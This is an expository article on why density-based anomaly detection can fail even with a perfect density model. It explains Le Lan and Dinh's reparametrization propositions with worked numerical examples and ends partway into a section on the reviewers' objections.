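# Why a perfect density model cannot define what counts as an anomaly

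## Anomalies, probability and density

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that depart from some normal pattern. Banks use it to catch fraudulent card payments, network administrators to catch intrusions, and manufacturers to find damaged parts. Labelled examples of anomalies are seldom plentiful, because anomalies are rare and too varied to list in advance. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) describes the common remedy, which is to learn a model of the normal data and treat large deviations from it as anomalies.

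One probabilistic way to detect anomalies is to estimate the density of the normal data across the input space and flag inputs where it is low. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, first circulated in 2020, Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh (2021) argued that this method can fail even when the density is known exactly. Their argument depends on how a density differs from a probability.

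### Anomalies, outliers and out-of-distribution inputs

Some researchers treat related terms such as "anomaly" and "outlier" as synonyms, while others distinguish them, according to the survey *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022). Ruff and colleagues illustrate the stricter usage with cats as the normal class. A dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different source, whereas a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier because it is an improbable draw from the normal source. They use one word for both because, they say, the detection methods are essentially the same.

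Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a newer term that developed in work on classifiers. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it as detecting test inputs from a distribution other than the training distribution. For most classification tasks they take this to mean inputs with new labels, so a selfie sent to a food classifier is OOD. In the broader sense relevant to density methods, normal data come from an in-distribution, the points to be detected come from an out-distribution, and the detector must decide which one produced a given input.

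Outliers are by definition improbable under the in-distribution, whereas anomalies are defined by coming from a different source and can therefore occur where normal data are plentiful.

### The probability of a region and the density at a point

Suppose a machine drops a ball at random into a slot 10 centimetres long, with no part of the slot favoured. Positions along the slot run from 0 to 0.1 metres. The probability that the ball lands between 0.02 and 0.05 is 0.3, because that stretch is three tenths of the slot. The probability that it lands at exactly 0.03, to infinitely many decimal places, is zero, as it is for every other single point. The probabilities of single points therefore cannot be used to compare one position with another.

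Probability density is probability per unit of length near a point (per unit of area or volume when there are more coordinates). Here it is 1 / 0.1 = 10 per metre everywhere in the slot. Density can exceed 1 because only probabilities are limited to at most 1. Multiplying the density by the length of a region gives the probability of that region, so a region 0.03 metres long has probability 10 × 0.03 = 0.3. Where the density varies from point to point, the probability is the integral of the density over the region.

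The density of 10 also depends on the unit of length. With position in centimetres it would be 0.1 per centimetre, although the ball and the slot are the same. The change-of-variables formula gives the corresponding conversion for any smooth change of coordinates.

Events in a high-density region can also be rare, because density depends on the size of the region as well as its probability. Suppose a distribution spreads 5% of its probability evenly over an interval of length 0.001 and the other 95% evenly over an interval of length 95. The density is 50 in the short interval and 0.01 in the long one. Points in the short interval have 5,000 times the density of the others, but they make up only about one in twenty draws.

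### Density scoring

Le Lan and Dinh first examine density scoring. Under this rule, a point x is an anomaly if p(x) ≤ τ and normal otherwise, where p(x) is the density of normal data at x and τ is a chosen threshold. The usual way to set τ is to fix in advance the share of normal data that should be classified as normal, for example 95%. In practice, one computes p(x) for a large sample of normal points and sets τ so that 5% of the values lie below it.

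This fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5%. It doesn't show how many anomalies the detector will catch, because the calculation used only normal data. Someone who fears missed cases more than false alarms can raise τ, but they can still predict only the false-alarm rate.

Le Lan and Dinh credit the approach to Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Engineers using neural networks in industry had trouble showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified inputs that differ greatly from the training data as an important source of errors. He proposed a quantitative way to assess novelty and tested it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

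Requiring that 95% of normal data pass does not determine a unique rule. Take the standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 95% of its probability, and so do the interval from −2.33 to 1.75 and the half-line below 1.645. Cutting any share of the remaining 5% from the lower tail and the rest from the upper tail gives infinitely many such regions. Even removing only the narrow strip between −0.063 and 0.063 leaves 95%, and a detector built on that region would flag the centre of the bell curve while passing a value of 40.

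Hardly anyone would accept that last detector, and density scoring excludes it. With the threshold at 0.058, the density at ±1.96, the rule returns the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. This is the shortest region that holds 95% of the probability, and the same argument works for any density. If a region includes some points with density 0.03 and leaves out some with density 0.3, a piece of length 0.01 at the lower density and a piece of length 0.001 at the higher density each carry a probability of 0.0003. Replacing the first piece with the second keeps the region's probability at 95% and shortens it by 0.009. When no such replacement is possible, every point inside the region has a density at least as high as every point outside.

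Density scoring therefore amounts to choosing the smallest region that holds the required probability. Ruff and colleagues trace this choice to what they call the concentration assumption, that normal data occupy a small, bounded part of the space while anomalies need not be concentrated. "Small" here typically refers to ordinary volume in whatever coordinates the data happen to have.

### The CIFAR-10 and SVHN result

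When x is a single number, a histogram can estimate p(x). For images, researchers train neural networks that assign a density to every possible input, adjusting them to maximize the average log-density of the training data. Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN predict a distribution for each pixel given the pixels before it, while normalizing flows such as Glow map the image invertibly to a Gaussian and account for the change in volume. Both compute the model's density exactly, whereas variational autoencoders (VAEs) give only a lower bound on it. Even an exactly computed model density may be far from the true density.

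The standard metric for such detectors is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the fraction of anomalies correctly flagged against the fraction of normal points wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that the detector scores a random anomaly as more anomalous than a random normal point. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the detector separates the two groups to some degree but tends to score normal points as more anomalous than anomalies.

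Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a small version of Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The model assigned a higher average log-density to SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers in the same format, than to unseen CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the unseen CIFAR-10 photographs 3.464. Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of coordinates, so a lower figure means a higher density.

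Each image has 3,072 coordinates (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the gap of about one bit per coordinate adds up to some 3,300 bits per image. The geometric mean density of the house numbers was therefore higher by a factor of about 2 to the power 3,300, and a rule that scores images by density would have rated them as more normal than the photographs of dogs and trucks.

The histograms showed the whole SVHN dataset shifted towards higher density, so a few outliers could not account for the averages. PixelCNN and a VAE gave the same reversal, and averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on pictures of clothing, it also gave higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give higher density to CIFAR-10 photographs. Images of a single colour received the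 highest densities, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

Later work has reproduced the finding many times. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, report an AUROC below 10% for this pair of datasets, which means that the house number has the higher density in more than nine out of ten random pairings. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) reports the same ordering in a study of models for scientific use. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) extends the finding beyond photographs to recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Artificially smoothed signals received higher densities than genuine ones, and the most heavily altered signals received the highest.

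### A bad estimate or the wrong criterion

Such a reversal could have two causes. The network may have estimated the density badly, so that its estimate at a house number is far above the tiny true density of CIFAR-10 photographs. Or the estimate may be good enough, and low density may be the wrong test for anomalies.

There is evidence that the networks themselves are biased towards simple images. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of model and found smooth, plain images at the top almost every time. They then retrained Glow on a single complicated photograph. The new model's ranking of the test images still had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with that of the model trained on the full dataset, where 1 would mean an identical order. One photograph contains almost no information about which other photographs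 are common, so much of the ranking probably comes from the network and the way it learns, though Lu and colleagues do not claim to know why.

Still, a reversal can occur even when the density is known exactly. Let the normal data follow the standard Gaussian and let the anomalies follow a Gaussian with the same mean and half the standard deviation. Flagging points where the density of the normal data is low will pick out points far from 0, but the anomalies cluster around 0. The AUROC is about 0.30, clearly worse than guessing. Nalisnick and colleagues explained their own result in much the same way. In pixel values, SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance, so the house numbers "sit inside" the photographs.

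A general identity, which Kim and Yoon take from work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, shows when this happens. Let P be the in-distribution, Q the out-distribution and M the model. Then

(average log M over P) − (average log M over Q) = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P).

Density scoring needs the left side to be positive, which means that normal data have the higher log-density on average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two distributions differ and is zero only if they are the same. H is entropy, which is larger for a more spread-out distribution. A perfect model has KL(P‖M) = 0, but the left side can still be negative if Q is sufficiently less spread out than P. In the Gaussian example, using natural logarithms, KL(Q‖M) is 0.318 and the entropy difference is −0.693, so the left side is −0.375.

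Kim and Yoon also added slight random noise to the SVHN images, which raised their entropy, and the AUROC rose from very low values to nearly 1. This fits the identity, but a badly estimated density that assigns higher values to smoother images would respond to noise in the same way. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) proposes a different outlier test for the same kind of model and interprets its success as a sign that the failure of density-based tests need not mean the model is badly calibrated.

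Experiments on photographs cannot settle how much each fault contributes, because nobody knows the true density of photographs and so nobody can measure a network's error against it. Le Lan and Dinh avoid this problem by assuming a perfect density model, one with unlimited data and capacity whose density equals the true density at every point. Such a model has no estimation error, so any remaining failure has to come from the criterion, and neither more data nor a larger network would remove it. The assumption leaves open the cause of the SVHN reversal, which other researchers have blamed on misestimation.

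## How a change of coordinates can give any point any density

After setting aside estimation error, Le Lan and Dinh base their argument on reparametrization, which means rewriting the same data in other coordinates by an invertible map. Anyone can recover the old coordinates from the new ones, so the rewriting loses no information. But it changes the density at each point by a factor that usually varies from point to point and is given by a formula from calculus.

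### The change-of-variables formula

Suppose that a quantity x has density p(x), and that someone records z = f(x) in its place, where f is smooth and strictly increasing. Take a short interval from x to x + h. Its probability is approximately p(x) × h. The map sends it to the interval from f(x) to f(x + h), whose length is approximately f′(x) × h, where f′(x) is the slope of f at x. An observation falls in the new interval exactly when it falls in the old one, so the two have the same probability. If q(z) is the density in the new coordinate, then

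q(z) × f′(x) × h ≈ p(x) × h.

Cancelling h and letting the interval shrink to nothing makes the relation exact:

q(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|, where z = f(x).

The absolute value is needed because decreasing maps have negative slope. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), a mathematical primer, gives one of the simplest examples, doubling a variable that is uniform between 0 and 1. The same probability now covers twice the length, so the density falls from 1 to 1/2. The slot's conversion from metres to centimetres is the same kind of map, with slope 100.

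With several coordinates, the Jacobian determinant replaces the slope. The Jacobian matrix lists how fast each new coordinate changes with each old one, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the map multiplies the volume of a small neighbourhood. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) explains that a neighbourhood must carry the same probability before and after the map, so the density falls where the map expands space and rises where it contracts it. The new density is q(z) = p(x) / |det J(x)|, the formula Glow uses to account for the change in volume.

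### A logarithm reverses the order

Let x be a waiting time in minutes with the exponential density e^(−x) for x above 0. Long waits are rare. The density is 0.990 at x = 0.01 and 0.050 at x = 3.

If we instead record the natural logarithm, z = log x, we have to divide the density by the logarithm's slope, 1/x. This is the same as multiplying by x, so the new density is x × e^(−x), which is 0.0099 at x = 0.01 and 0.149 at x = 3. The short wait has about 20 times the density of the long one when we measure in minutes, but on the logarithmic scale the long wait has about 15 times the density of the short one.

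The order reverses because the two scales measure length differently. On the logarithmic scale, the stretch from 0.01 to 0.02 minutes is as long as the stretch from 3 to 6, since each is a doubling. In minutes, the first stretch is 300 times shorter. On either scale, the probability of a wait between 0.01 and 0.02 minutes is 0.00985, and the probability of a wait between 3 and 6 minutes is 0.0473. Dividing these probabilities by the lengths in minutes gives average densities of 0.985 and 0.016. Dividing them by the logarithmic length, 0.693 for both, gives 0.014 and 0.068.

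The change of scale also reverses which of the two waits density scoring flags. With a threshold that passes 95% of normal waits, the rule in minutes flags every wait above 2.996, so it flags a wait of 3 minutes and passes one of 0.01. On the logarithmic scale, the density threshold is about 0.041, and the rule flags waits below 0.042 minutes or above 4.77, so it passes the 3-minute wait and flags the 0.01-minute one. Both detectors use the exact density and have a 5% false-alarm rate.

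Both calculations are correct. If x were the time between two clicks on a website, the logarithmic detector would catch software that clicks faster than any person could, and the detector that uses minutes would catch only users who had stopped clicking for a long time. Which detector is better depends on what the operator wants to find, and that can't be determined from the density of normal waits.

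### Which maps keep the order

A linear map, z = ax + b, cannot reverse which of two points has the higher density. Its slope is a everywhere, so it divides every density by the same number. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) point out in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* that this includes standardization, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. In several dimensions, an invertible linear map has a constant Jacobian determinant, so it also preserves the order.

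Even a linear map can change which points are flagged if the threshold is a fixed number. A rule that flags densities of 1 or less would pass the whole slot in metres, where the density is 10, and flag the whole slot in centimetres, where it is 0.1. Kasieczka and colleagues therefore describe a more robust protocol, which flags the rarest events up to a fixed fraction of the total. The usual threshold for density scoring already works this way. With such a threshold, changing units does not affect which points are flagged, but taking a logarithm still can. It did so for the waiting times, even though both detectors flagged exactly 5% of normal data.

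In a non-linear example, Kasieczka and colleagues take a standard Gaussian variable x and rewrite it as e^(−x), which multiplies the density at each point by e^x. The points x = −2 and x = 2 both have density 0.054 in the old coordinate, but 0.007 and 0.399 in the new one. The point x = 2 now has the same density as x = 0, the old peak, and the new peak is at x = 1.

Switching between familiar coordinate systems can have the same effect. Le Lan and Dinh use the example of changing from Cartesian to spherical coordinates, which describe a point by its distance r from the centre and two angles. In three dimensions, this multiplies the density by r² × sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical axis. Take a three-dimensional standard Gaussian and two points level with its centre, so that sin θ = 1, at distances 0.1 and 1.5 from it. The nearer point has the higher Cartesian density (0.063 against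 0.021) but the lower spherical density (0.0006 against 0.046). A box of fixed size in distance and angle has very little volume near the centre, so it holds little probability there even though the Cartesian density is at its peak.

### Making every point equally dense

A suitable map can remove the differences in density altogether. The cumulative distribution function F(x) is the probability of a value at or below x. Moving x up by a small h adds a probability of p(x) × h, so the slope of F at x is the density itself. Recording z = F(x) therefore divides each density by itself:

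q(z) = p(x) / p(x) = 1.

This amounts to replacing each value with its percentile. For the waiting times, F(x) = 1 − e^(−x), so a wait of 0.01 becomes 0.00995 and a wait of 3 becomes 0.950. Every wait now has density 1, so "no point is rarer than any other", as Kasieczka and colleagues put it. A threshold below 1 flags nothing and a threshold of 1 or more flags everything, so no threshold flags 5%.

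For data with several coordinates, Le Lan and Dinh use the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement, which applies the same idea one coordinate at a time. The first new coordinate is the percentile of x₁. The second is the percentile of x₂ among points with the same x₁, the third is the percentile of x₃ among points with the same x₁ and x₂, and so on.

Papamakarios and colleagues prove that the result is uniform. Each new coordinate depends only on the old coordinates up to its own position, so the Jacobian matrix is triangular and its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. Those entries are the density of x₁, the density of x₂ given x₁, and so on, and by the chain rule of probability their product is the joint density p(x). Dividing p(x) by this determinant gives the new density, which is 1 everywhere in a cube with sides of length 1. The proof needs a density that is positive everywhere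 and conditional probabilities that vary smoothly.

Suppose x₁ is exponential with density e^(−x₁) and x₂, given x₁, is exponential with mean x₁. The joint density, e^(−x₁) × (1/x₁) × e^(−x₂/x₁), is 0.135 at (1, 1) and 3.33 at (0.1, 0.1). If we change the coordinates to 1 − e^(−x₁) and 1 − e^(−x₂/x₁), these points become (0.632, 0.632) and (0.095, 0.632), and both have density 1.

The points in the cube are the original data in different coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh argue that if nobody can tell the anomalies apart by density in the cube, then anomaly detection in general should be just as hard. This inference depends on their invariance principle, which requires that a perfect detector's classifications stay the same under any continuous invertible reparametrization. The calculation does not depend on that principle, and it holds in any number of dimensions.

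A change of coordinates can turn one distribution into another by mapping the first to a uniform distribution and then mapping the uniform distribution to the second. Shell No5's *Anomaly Detection and Invertible Reparameterizations*, a blog post about Le Lan and Dinh's paper, does this with two beta distributions, which are defined on the interval from 0 to 1. A simple pair has densities 2x and 2(1 − y). Matching percentiles gives the map y = 1 − √(1 − x²), which keeps 0 and 1 fixed and is increasing, so points stay in the same order. It takes x = 0.1, with density 0.2, to y = 0.005, with density 1.99, and x = 0.9, with density 1.8, to y = 0.564, with density 0.87. The map therefore reverses which of the two points has the higher density.

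### Proposition 1: any score can become the density

Le Lan and Dinh's Proposition 1 extends this from a constant density to almost any pattern of densities. Let X have a strictly positive density p on a convex domain (one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points). Let s be a continuous function on the domain that never falls below some fixed positive number. Then there is a continuous invertible map f such that the density of f(X) at f(x) equals s(x) for every x.

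The proof constructs the map. Write a for all of a point's coordinates except the last, and b for the last. The map leaves a alone and replaces b with

the integral of p(a, t) / s(a, t) over t from 0 to b.

If s never falls below c, then p/s never exceeds p/c, so the integral is finite on any line where the integral of p is finite. The integral of p is finite on all but a negligible set of lines, because the total probability is 1. If the domain does not contain 0, the integral can start elsewhere, which only shifts the new coordinate.

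The map is also invertible. We can read a directly from the new coordinates. Since p and s are both positive, the integral strictly increases with b when a is fixed, so only one b gives the observed integral.

What remains is the determinant. The first coordinates map to themselves, so the Jacobian matrix is triangular with ones on the diagonal, except for the last entry, which is the rate at which the integral grows with b, namely p(x)/s(x). The determinant is therefore p(x)/s(x), and the change-of-variables formula gives

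p(x) / (p(x) / s(x)) = s(x).

For example, let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so p(x) = 1, and let the score be 0.1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and 1 elsewhere. The map leaves values below 0.4 unchanged. Between 0.4 and 0.6 its slope is 1/0.1 = 10, so that interval becomes ten times as long and runs from 0.4 to 2.4. Values above 0.6 shift up by 1.8, so the new range ends at 2.8. The stretched part still has a probability of 0.2, now spread over a length of 2, so its density is 0.1. The proposition requires a continuous score, and this one jumps at 0.4 and 0.6, but replacing each jump with a steep ramp gives almost the same result. The scores don't have to average to any particular value, because the length of the new range adjusts to fit them.

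Le Lan and Dinh use the same method to make a detector miss every anomaly. They choose a ball of truly normal points with total probability below one half, and give it a score of 0.1 and everything else a score of 1. Density scoring in the new coordinates then flags the ball and passes everything else, including all the true anomalies. If the ball has a probability of 5% and the operator asked for a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector has exactly that rate and a detection rate of zero.

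A well-chosen score can completely reverse a density ranking. One such score is s(x) = 1/p(x), which the proposition allows whenever the density p has an upper limit. The slope of the map is then p(x)². For the waiting times, the new coordinate is (1 − e^(−2x))/2, which runs from 0 to 0.5, and the density at a wait of x becomes e^x, which is 1.01 at x = 0.01 and 20.1 at x = 3. Longer waits now have higher density, so density scoring would flag the shortest waits as anomalies.

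Someone who knew where the anomalies were could also use the proposition to improve a detector, by choosing coordinates that give the anomalies low density so that density scoring catches them. Le Lan and Dinh observe that finding such coordinates requires knowing p(x)/s(x), the ratio of the original density to the wanted score. The operator would therefore need to know which points are anomalous before using the detector to find them.

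The construction changes only one coordinate, which in a CIFAR-10 image is one colour value of one pixel, and leaves the other 3,071 alone. That coordinate may have to be distorted enormously. Undoing Glow's gap of about 3,300 bits between the house numbers and the photographs would require a relative stretch of 2 to the power 3,300, far larger than standard computer arithmetic can represent. If the same correction is spread over all the coordinates, the gap is about 1.08 bits per coordinate, so each one needs to be stretched only about 2.1 times as much near the house numbers as near the photographs.

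### Proposition 2: exchanging two points within a fixed distribution

One could respond to Proposition 1 by fixing the distribution in advance. Several representation learning methods train a network to map the data to a standard distribution, often a Gaussian, whose high-density and low-density regions are well understood. If the new coordinates must follow that distribution, nobody can stretch or squeeze the space arbitrarily.

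A change of coordinates can swap the densities of two points even if it leaves the whole distribution unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh's Proposition 2 proves this for any strictly positive density on a convex domain with at least two dimensions, and for any two points in the domain's interior. The change of coordinates is a continuous, invertible map from the domain to itself. In a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, for example, the density is 0.159 at the centre and 0.00005 at (4, 0). Some such map swaps these two points, and the transformed data still follow the same Gaussian.

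The proof swaps two points by rotating the space around their midpoint, through an angle that shrinks with distance. Suppose points are uniformly distributed in a square with sides of length 1, and the two to be swapped are (0.3, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.5). Each is 0.2 from their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). The rotation turns every point at that distance by 180 degrees, so the two change places. The angle falls to 90 degrees at a distance of 0.25 and to zero at 0.3, and points further out don't move. In general, a point at distance r from the midpoint turns by 180 degrees × (R − r)/(R − r₀) if r is less than R, where r₀ is half the distance between the two points and R is the slightly larger radius at which the turning stops.

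This map is continuous, because neighbouring rings turn by nearly the same angle. It also preserves area, because each thin ring turns rigidly. A uniform distribution therefore stays uniform. In more than two dimensions, the rotation changes only one of the angles.

For a general distribution, Le Lan and Dinh first use the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement to turn it into a uniform one on the cube. A circle around the midpoint between the two points may not fit inside. For example, with (0.3, 0.95) and (0.7, 0.95), a circle of radius 0.2 sticks out through the top of the square. They then stretch the cube at right angles to the line between the points. Stretching the square sixfold upwards moves its top edge from 0.05 to 0.3 above the two points, which leaves room for a circle of radius 0.24. The stretch is linear, so the distribution remains uniform. After the rotation they undo the stretch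 and the rearrangement. Because the rotation keeps the distribution uniform, these reverse steps return the original distribution, with the two points exchanged.

The proposition needs two dimensions because rotation is impossible on a line. For a positive density on an interval, only two continuous invertible maps leave the distribution unchanged. One leaves every point in place, and the other swaps each percentile with its mirror image, such as the 1st with the 99th. For the waiting times, the second map swaps 0.01 with 4.61, so neither map swaps 0.01 with 3.

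Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a representation with a known distribution and the true density are not enough to control the density of individual points. A histogram of the new coordinates would match the standard distribution perfectly even if a normal point and an anomaly had swapped places. Because the map is continuous, the points near each one move with it.

Both propositions are existence results. The maps depend on the exact density, and nothing in the proofs suggests that an engineer or a trained network would produce one by accident. Le Lan and Dinh say that, to their knowledge, practitioners rarely tamper with input features to defeat density methods. They are more concerned with transformations that nobody intended as tampering. For example, manufacturers tuned film and image sensors to the "Shirley Card", a reference portrait for calibrating colour, and software may compress the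 range of brightness or shrink an image before a density model receives it.

### An example with ordinary pixel values

Their example in pixel space needs no unusual map. A pixel's colour consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, which here run from 0 to 256. Le Lan and Dinh draw each pixel from one of three uniform distributions. All three numbers are between 255 and 256 for white pixels, between 0 and 10 for black and between 10 and 11 for dark grey. These ranges form cubes, with a volume of 1 for white and grey and 1,000 for black. Grey has a probability of 0.0001, white has a fraction α of the remaining probability, and black has the rest.

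Le Lan and Dinh report equal densities of about 0.001 for white and black, which requires α = 1/1001, but the paper prints α as 1001^(−3). With the printed value, the density of white would be about 10^(−9), far below that of grey, and density scoring would flag the white pixels. A sample of 15,625 pixels, the number they drew, would almost certainly contain no white. The figures below use α = 1/1001.

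| Colour | Probability | Volume | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.9989 | 1,000 | 0.000999 |
| White | 0.000999 | 1 | 0.000999 |
| Dark grey | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |

A sample of 15,625 pixels contains on average about 16 white ones and one or two dark grey ones, and the rest are black. As an image, it looks like a black square with a few white specks, and most people would call the specks the anomalies. Black is 1,000 times as probable as white but occupies 1,000 times the volume, so the two have the same density. A density threshold between 0.0001 and 0.000999 flags only the dark grey pixels, which are hard to tell from the black ones by eye.

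One objection to the example is that dark grey is the rarest of the three colours, so a detector that flags it is not obviously wrong. The example shows more convincingly that white and black can be equally normal by density even when one is 1,000 times as common as the other.

Converting pixels to another standard scale can change which ones a density model flags as anomalies. Image files commonly store light intensity raised to a power of roughly 1/2.2, which gives dark tones more of the available range. Converting back to light intensity raises each stored value to the power 2.2, and the slope of that map grows as the stored value to the power 1.2. Over the three colour channels, the conversion expands volume, and so lowers density, about 98,000 times as much around white as around dark grey. If white was ten times as dense as dark grey before the conversion, it is nearly 10,000 times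 less dense afterwards. The density of black rises relative to both, so density scoring on light intensities can flag the white pixels and pass the dark grey ones.

According to Le Lan and Dinh, the problem persists even if we replace the pixels with a few coordinates that each correspond to one relevant property of the object, because a map can act on each coordinate separately. For example, a car's fuel use can be given in litres per 100 kilometres or in kilometres per litre. Switching from the first to the second multiplies the density by a factor proportional to the square of the litres. This raises the density of a car that uses 20 litres by 25 times as much as that of a car that uses 4, so a density ranking of cars can depend on which unit a country uses.

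### The probability of a set stays the same

These constructions do not change the probability of any set of points. The map moves the points and changes the length or volume of the set, and the density changes by exactly the factor needed to compensate. The four coordinates used above compare as follows for the waiting times.

| Coordinate | Density at x = 0.01 | Density at x = 3 | Length from x = 3 to x = 6 | Probability from x = 3 to x = 6 |
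|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.990 | 0.050 | 3 | 0.0473 |
| log x | 0.0099 | 0.149 | 0.693 | 0.0473 |
| 1 − e^(−x) | 1 | 1 | 0.0473 | 0.0473 |
| (1 − e^(−2x))/2 | 1.01 | 20.1 | 0.00124 | 0.0473 |

A set of anomalies with a probability of 1% keeps that probability in any coordinates. Shell No5 notes that defining the anomalies as a set of low probability would satisfy the invariance principle, but that this definition "gives no mechanism to construct" the set.

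Le Lan and Dinh make a related point about detectors that score regions by their probability. Invertible maps do not affect such scores, but someone has to choose how to divide the space into regions. If an analyst sorts the waiting times into bins one minute wide, the bin that contains 0.01 has a probability of 0.632 and the bin that contains 3 has a probability of 0.031. If the analyst uses bins that double in width, with edges at …, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4, … minutes, the bin that contains 0.01 has a probability of 0.008 and the bin that contains 3 has a probability of 0.117. Both sets of probabilities are correct in every coordinate system, but they rank the two waits in opposite orders because the bins differ.

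## Whether the definition of an anomaly should survive a change of coordinates

Nobody disputes the mathematics of reparametrization. The dispute is over whether it counts against density scoring, and this depends on the invariance principle. Le Lan and Dinh reach that principle by comparing anomaly detection with ordinary classification. Their argument has five premises:

1. Being anomalous belongs to an object, not to the way someone describes it.
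2. An invertible map of the description loses no information about the object.
3. With unlimited data and capacity, a perfect classifier gives the object the same label before and after such a map.
4. Anomaly detection also sorts objects into two classes, so a detector's verdicts should survive the map as well.
5. The verdicts of density scoring do not survive it.

If all five premises hold, density scoring is not a correct general method for finding anomalies, even with a perfect density model. The calculation with the waiting times is enough to show premise 5, so anyone defending density scoring has to reject one of the other four.

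### Whether being anomalous belongs to the object

Le Lan and Dinh distinguish an object from the record of it. A photograph depends on the object but also on the lighting, the camera's position, the lens and the sensor, and a bitmap is only one of many ways to store the result. They argue that practitioners who use density methods already treat the record as arbitrary, because these practitioners rarely justify their choice of representation.

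Premise 1 is plausible when an anomaly is something from a different source. A dog picture in a collection of cat pictures shows a dog in any file format, and a payment made with a stolen card is fraudulent whether the bank stores the amount or its logarithm.

The principle that an anomaly should remain one after a change of coordinates is less plausible for outliers. If the average wait is 1 minute, a wait of 3 minutes is further from the average than a wait of 0.01 minutes when we compare by subtraction, but the shorter wait is further when we compare by division, as a logarithmic scale does. More generally, the TransferLab of appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, writes in an article that most notions of an anomaly are tied to a measure of distance. Shell No5 likewise thinks that whether the principle is realistic depends on how one defines an anomaly.

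An outlier can have a fixed status once someone specifies the coordinates. "Unusually far from the average in minutes" is a definite property of a wait, and someone who has only the logarithms can check it by converting them back. So premise 1 can be true even of anomalies defined by low density, provided the definition includes the coordinates. The invariance principle is stronger because it requires a method to classify points the same way in different coordinates, even without information about which coordinates matter.

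### What an invertible map preserves

Premise 2 is mathematically true, apart from the numerical errors that Le Lan and Dinh mention, but it applies less widely in practice because many real representations are not invertible. appliedAI's example is network intrusion detection, which often uses a few statistics about each connection. Different connections can have the same statistics, so the principle does not determine whether a detector should give the same verdict on the statistics as on the full traffic.

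The phrase "no information" is also ambiguous. An invertible map lets anyone who knows it identify each original object, but it need not preserve any visible pattern in the data as a whole. Encryption is an extreme case. Anyone with the key can recover the original from an encrypted photograph, but without the key, a collection of well-encrypted photographs looks like random noise. Similarly, someone who sees only the uniform output of the percentile map cannot tell what the original distribution looked like.

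### Why classifiers pass the test

Le Lan and Dinh illustrate premise 3 with a classifier that labels points by whether they lie more than a distance of 1 from the origin. In Cartesian coordinates it has to sum the squared coordinates and compare the result with 1, while in spherical coordinates it only has to compare r² with 1. The spherical rule is simpler, and a small network trained on little data might learn it faster, but both rules give every point the same label. Le Lan and Dinh accept that the choice of representation matters in practice, but claim that its influence should vanish as data and capacity grow without limit.

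That claim is sound for classifiers, as the waiting times show. Suppose 1% of clicks come from software, whose waits have density 100e^(−100x) and average 0.01 minutes, and the other 99% come from people, whose waits have the usual density e^(−x). At a wait of 0.01 minutes, software contributes 0.01 × 36.8 = 0.368 to the density and people contribute 0.99 × 0.990 = 0.980, so about 27% of the clicks there come from software. Switching to the logarithmic scale divides both contributions by 100, so the share is still 27%. A classifier with enough labelled clicks would learn this share on either scale.

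Shell No5 suggests that another representation might separate normal points from anomalies better than the original one does. An invertible map cannot improve the best possible classifier, because it leaves unchanged the probability that a given point is an anomaly. It can help density scoring, which does not use that probability.

Premise 4, the step from classifiers to detectors, is the weakest. A verdict can survive a change of coordinates in two senses. In the weaker sense, we run the detector once and translate its verdicts. The rule that flags waits above 2.996 minutes becomes a rule that flags logarithms above 1.097, and it picks out the same waits. Every detector survives in this sense, including density scoring. In the stronger sense, we run the whole method again on the converted data, without using any information about the conversion, and check whether the verdicts match. The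 invariance principle needs the stronger sense, because density scoring fails only in that sense.

Classifiers survive in the stronger sense because each training example has a label that stays with the object when the coordinates change. A detector trained only on normal data has no labels, only the distribution, which the change of coordinates alters.

### The reviewers' objection and the particle example

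ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rejected Le Lan and Dinh's paper, which later appeared in the journal *Entropy*. appliedAI, which dates the rejection to ICLR 2020, reports that the reviewers respected the attempt to challenge current practice but did not accept that anomaly detection should be invariant under every continuous invertible map. appliedAI's author found the paper's workshop presentation thought-provoking but ultimately agreed with the reviewers.

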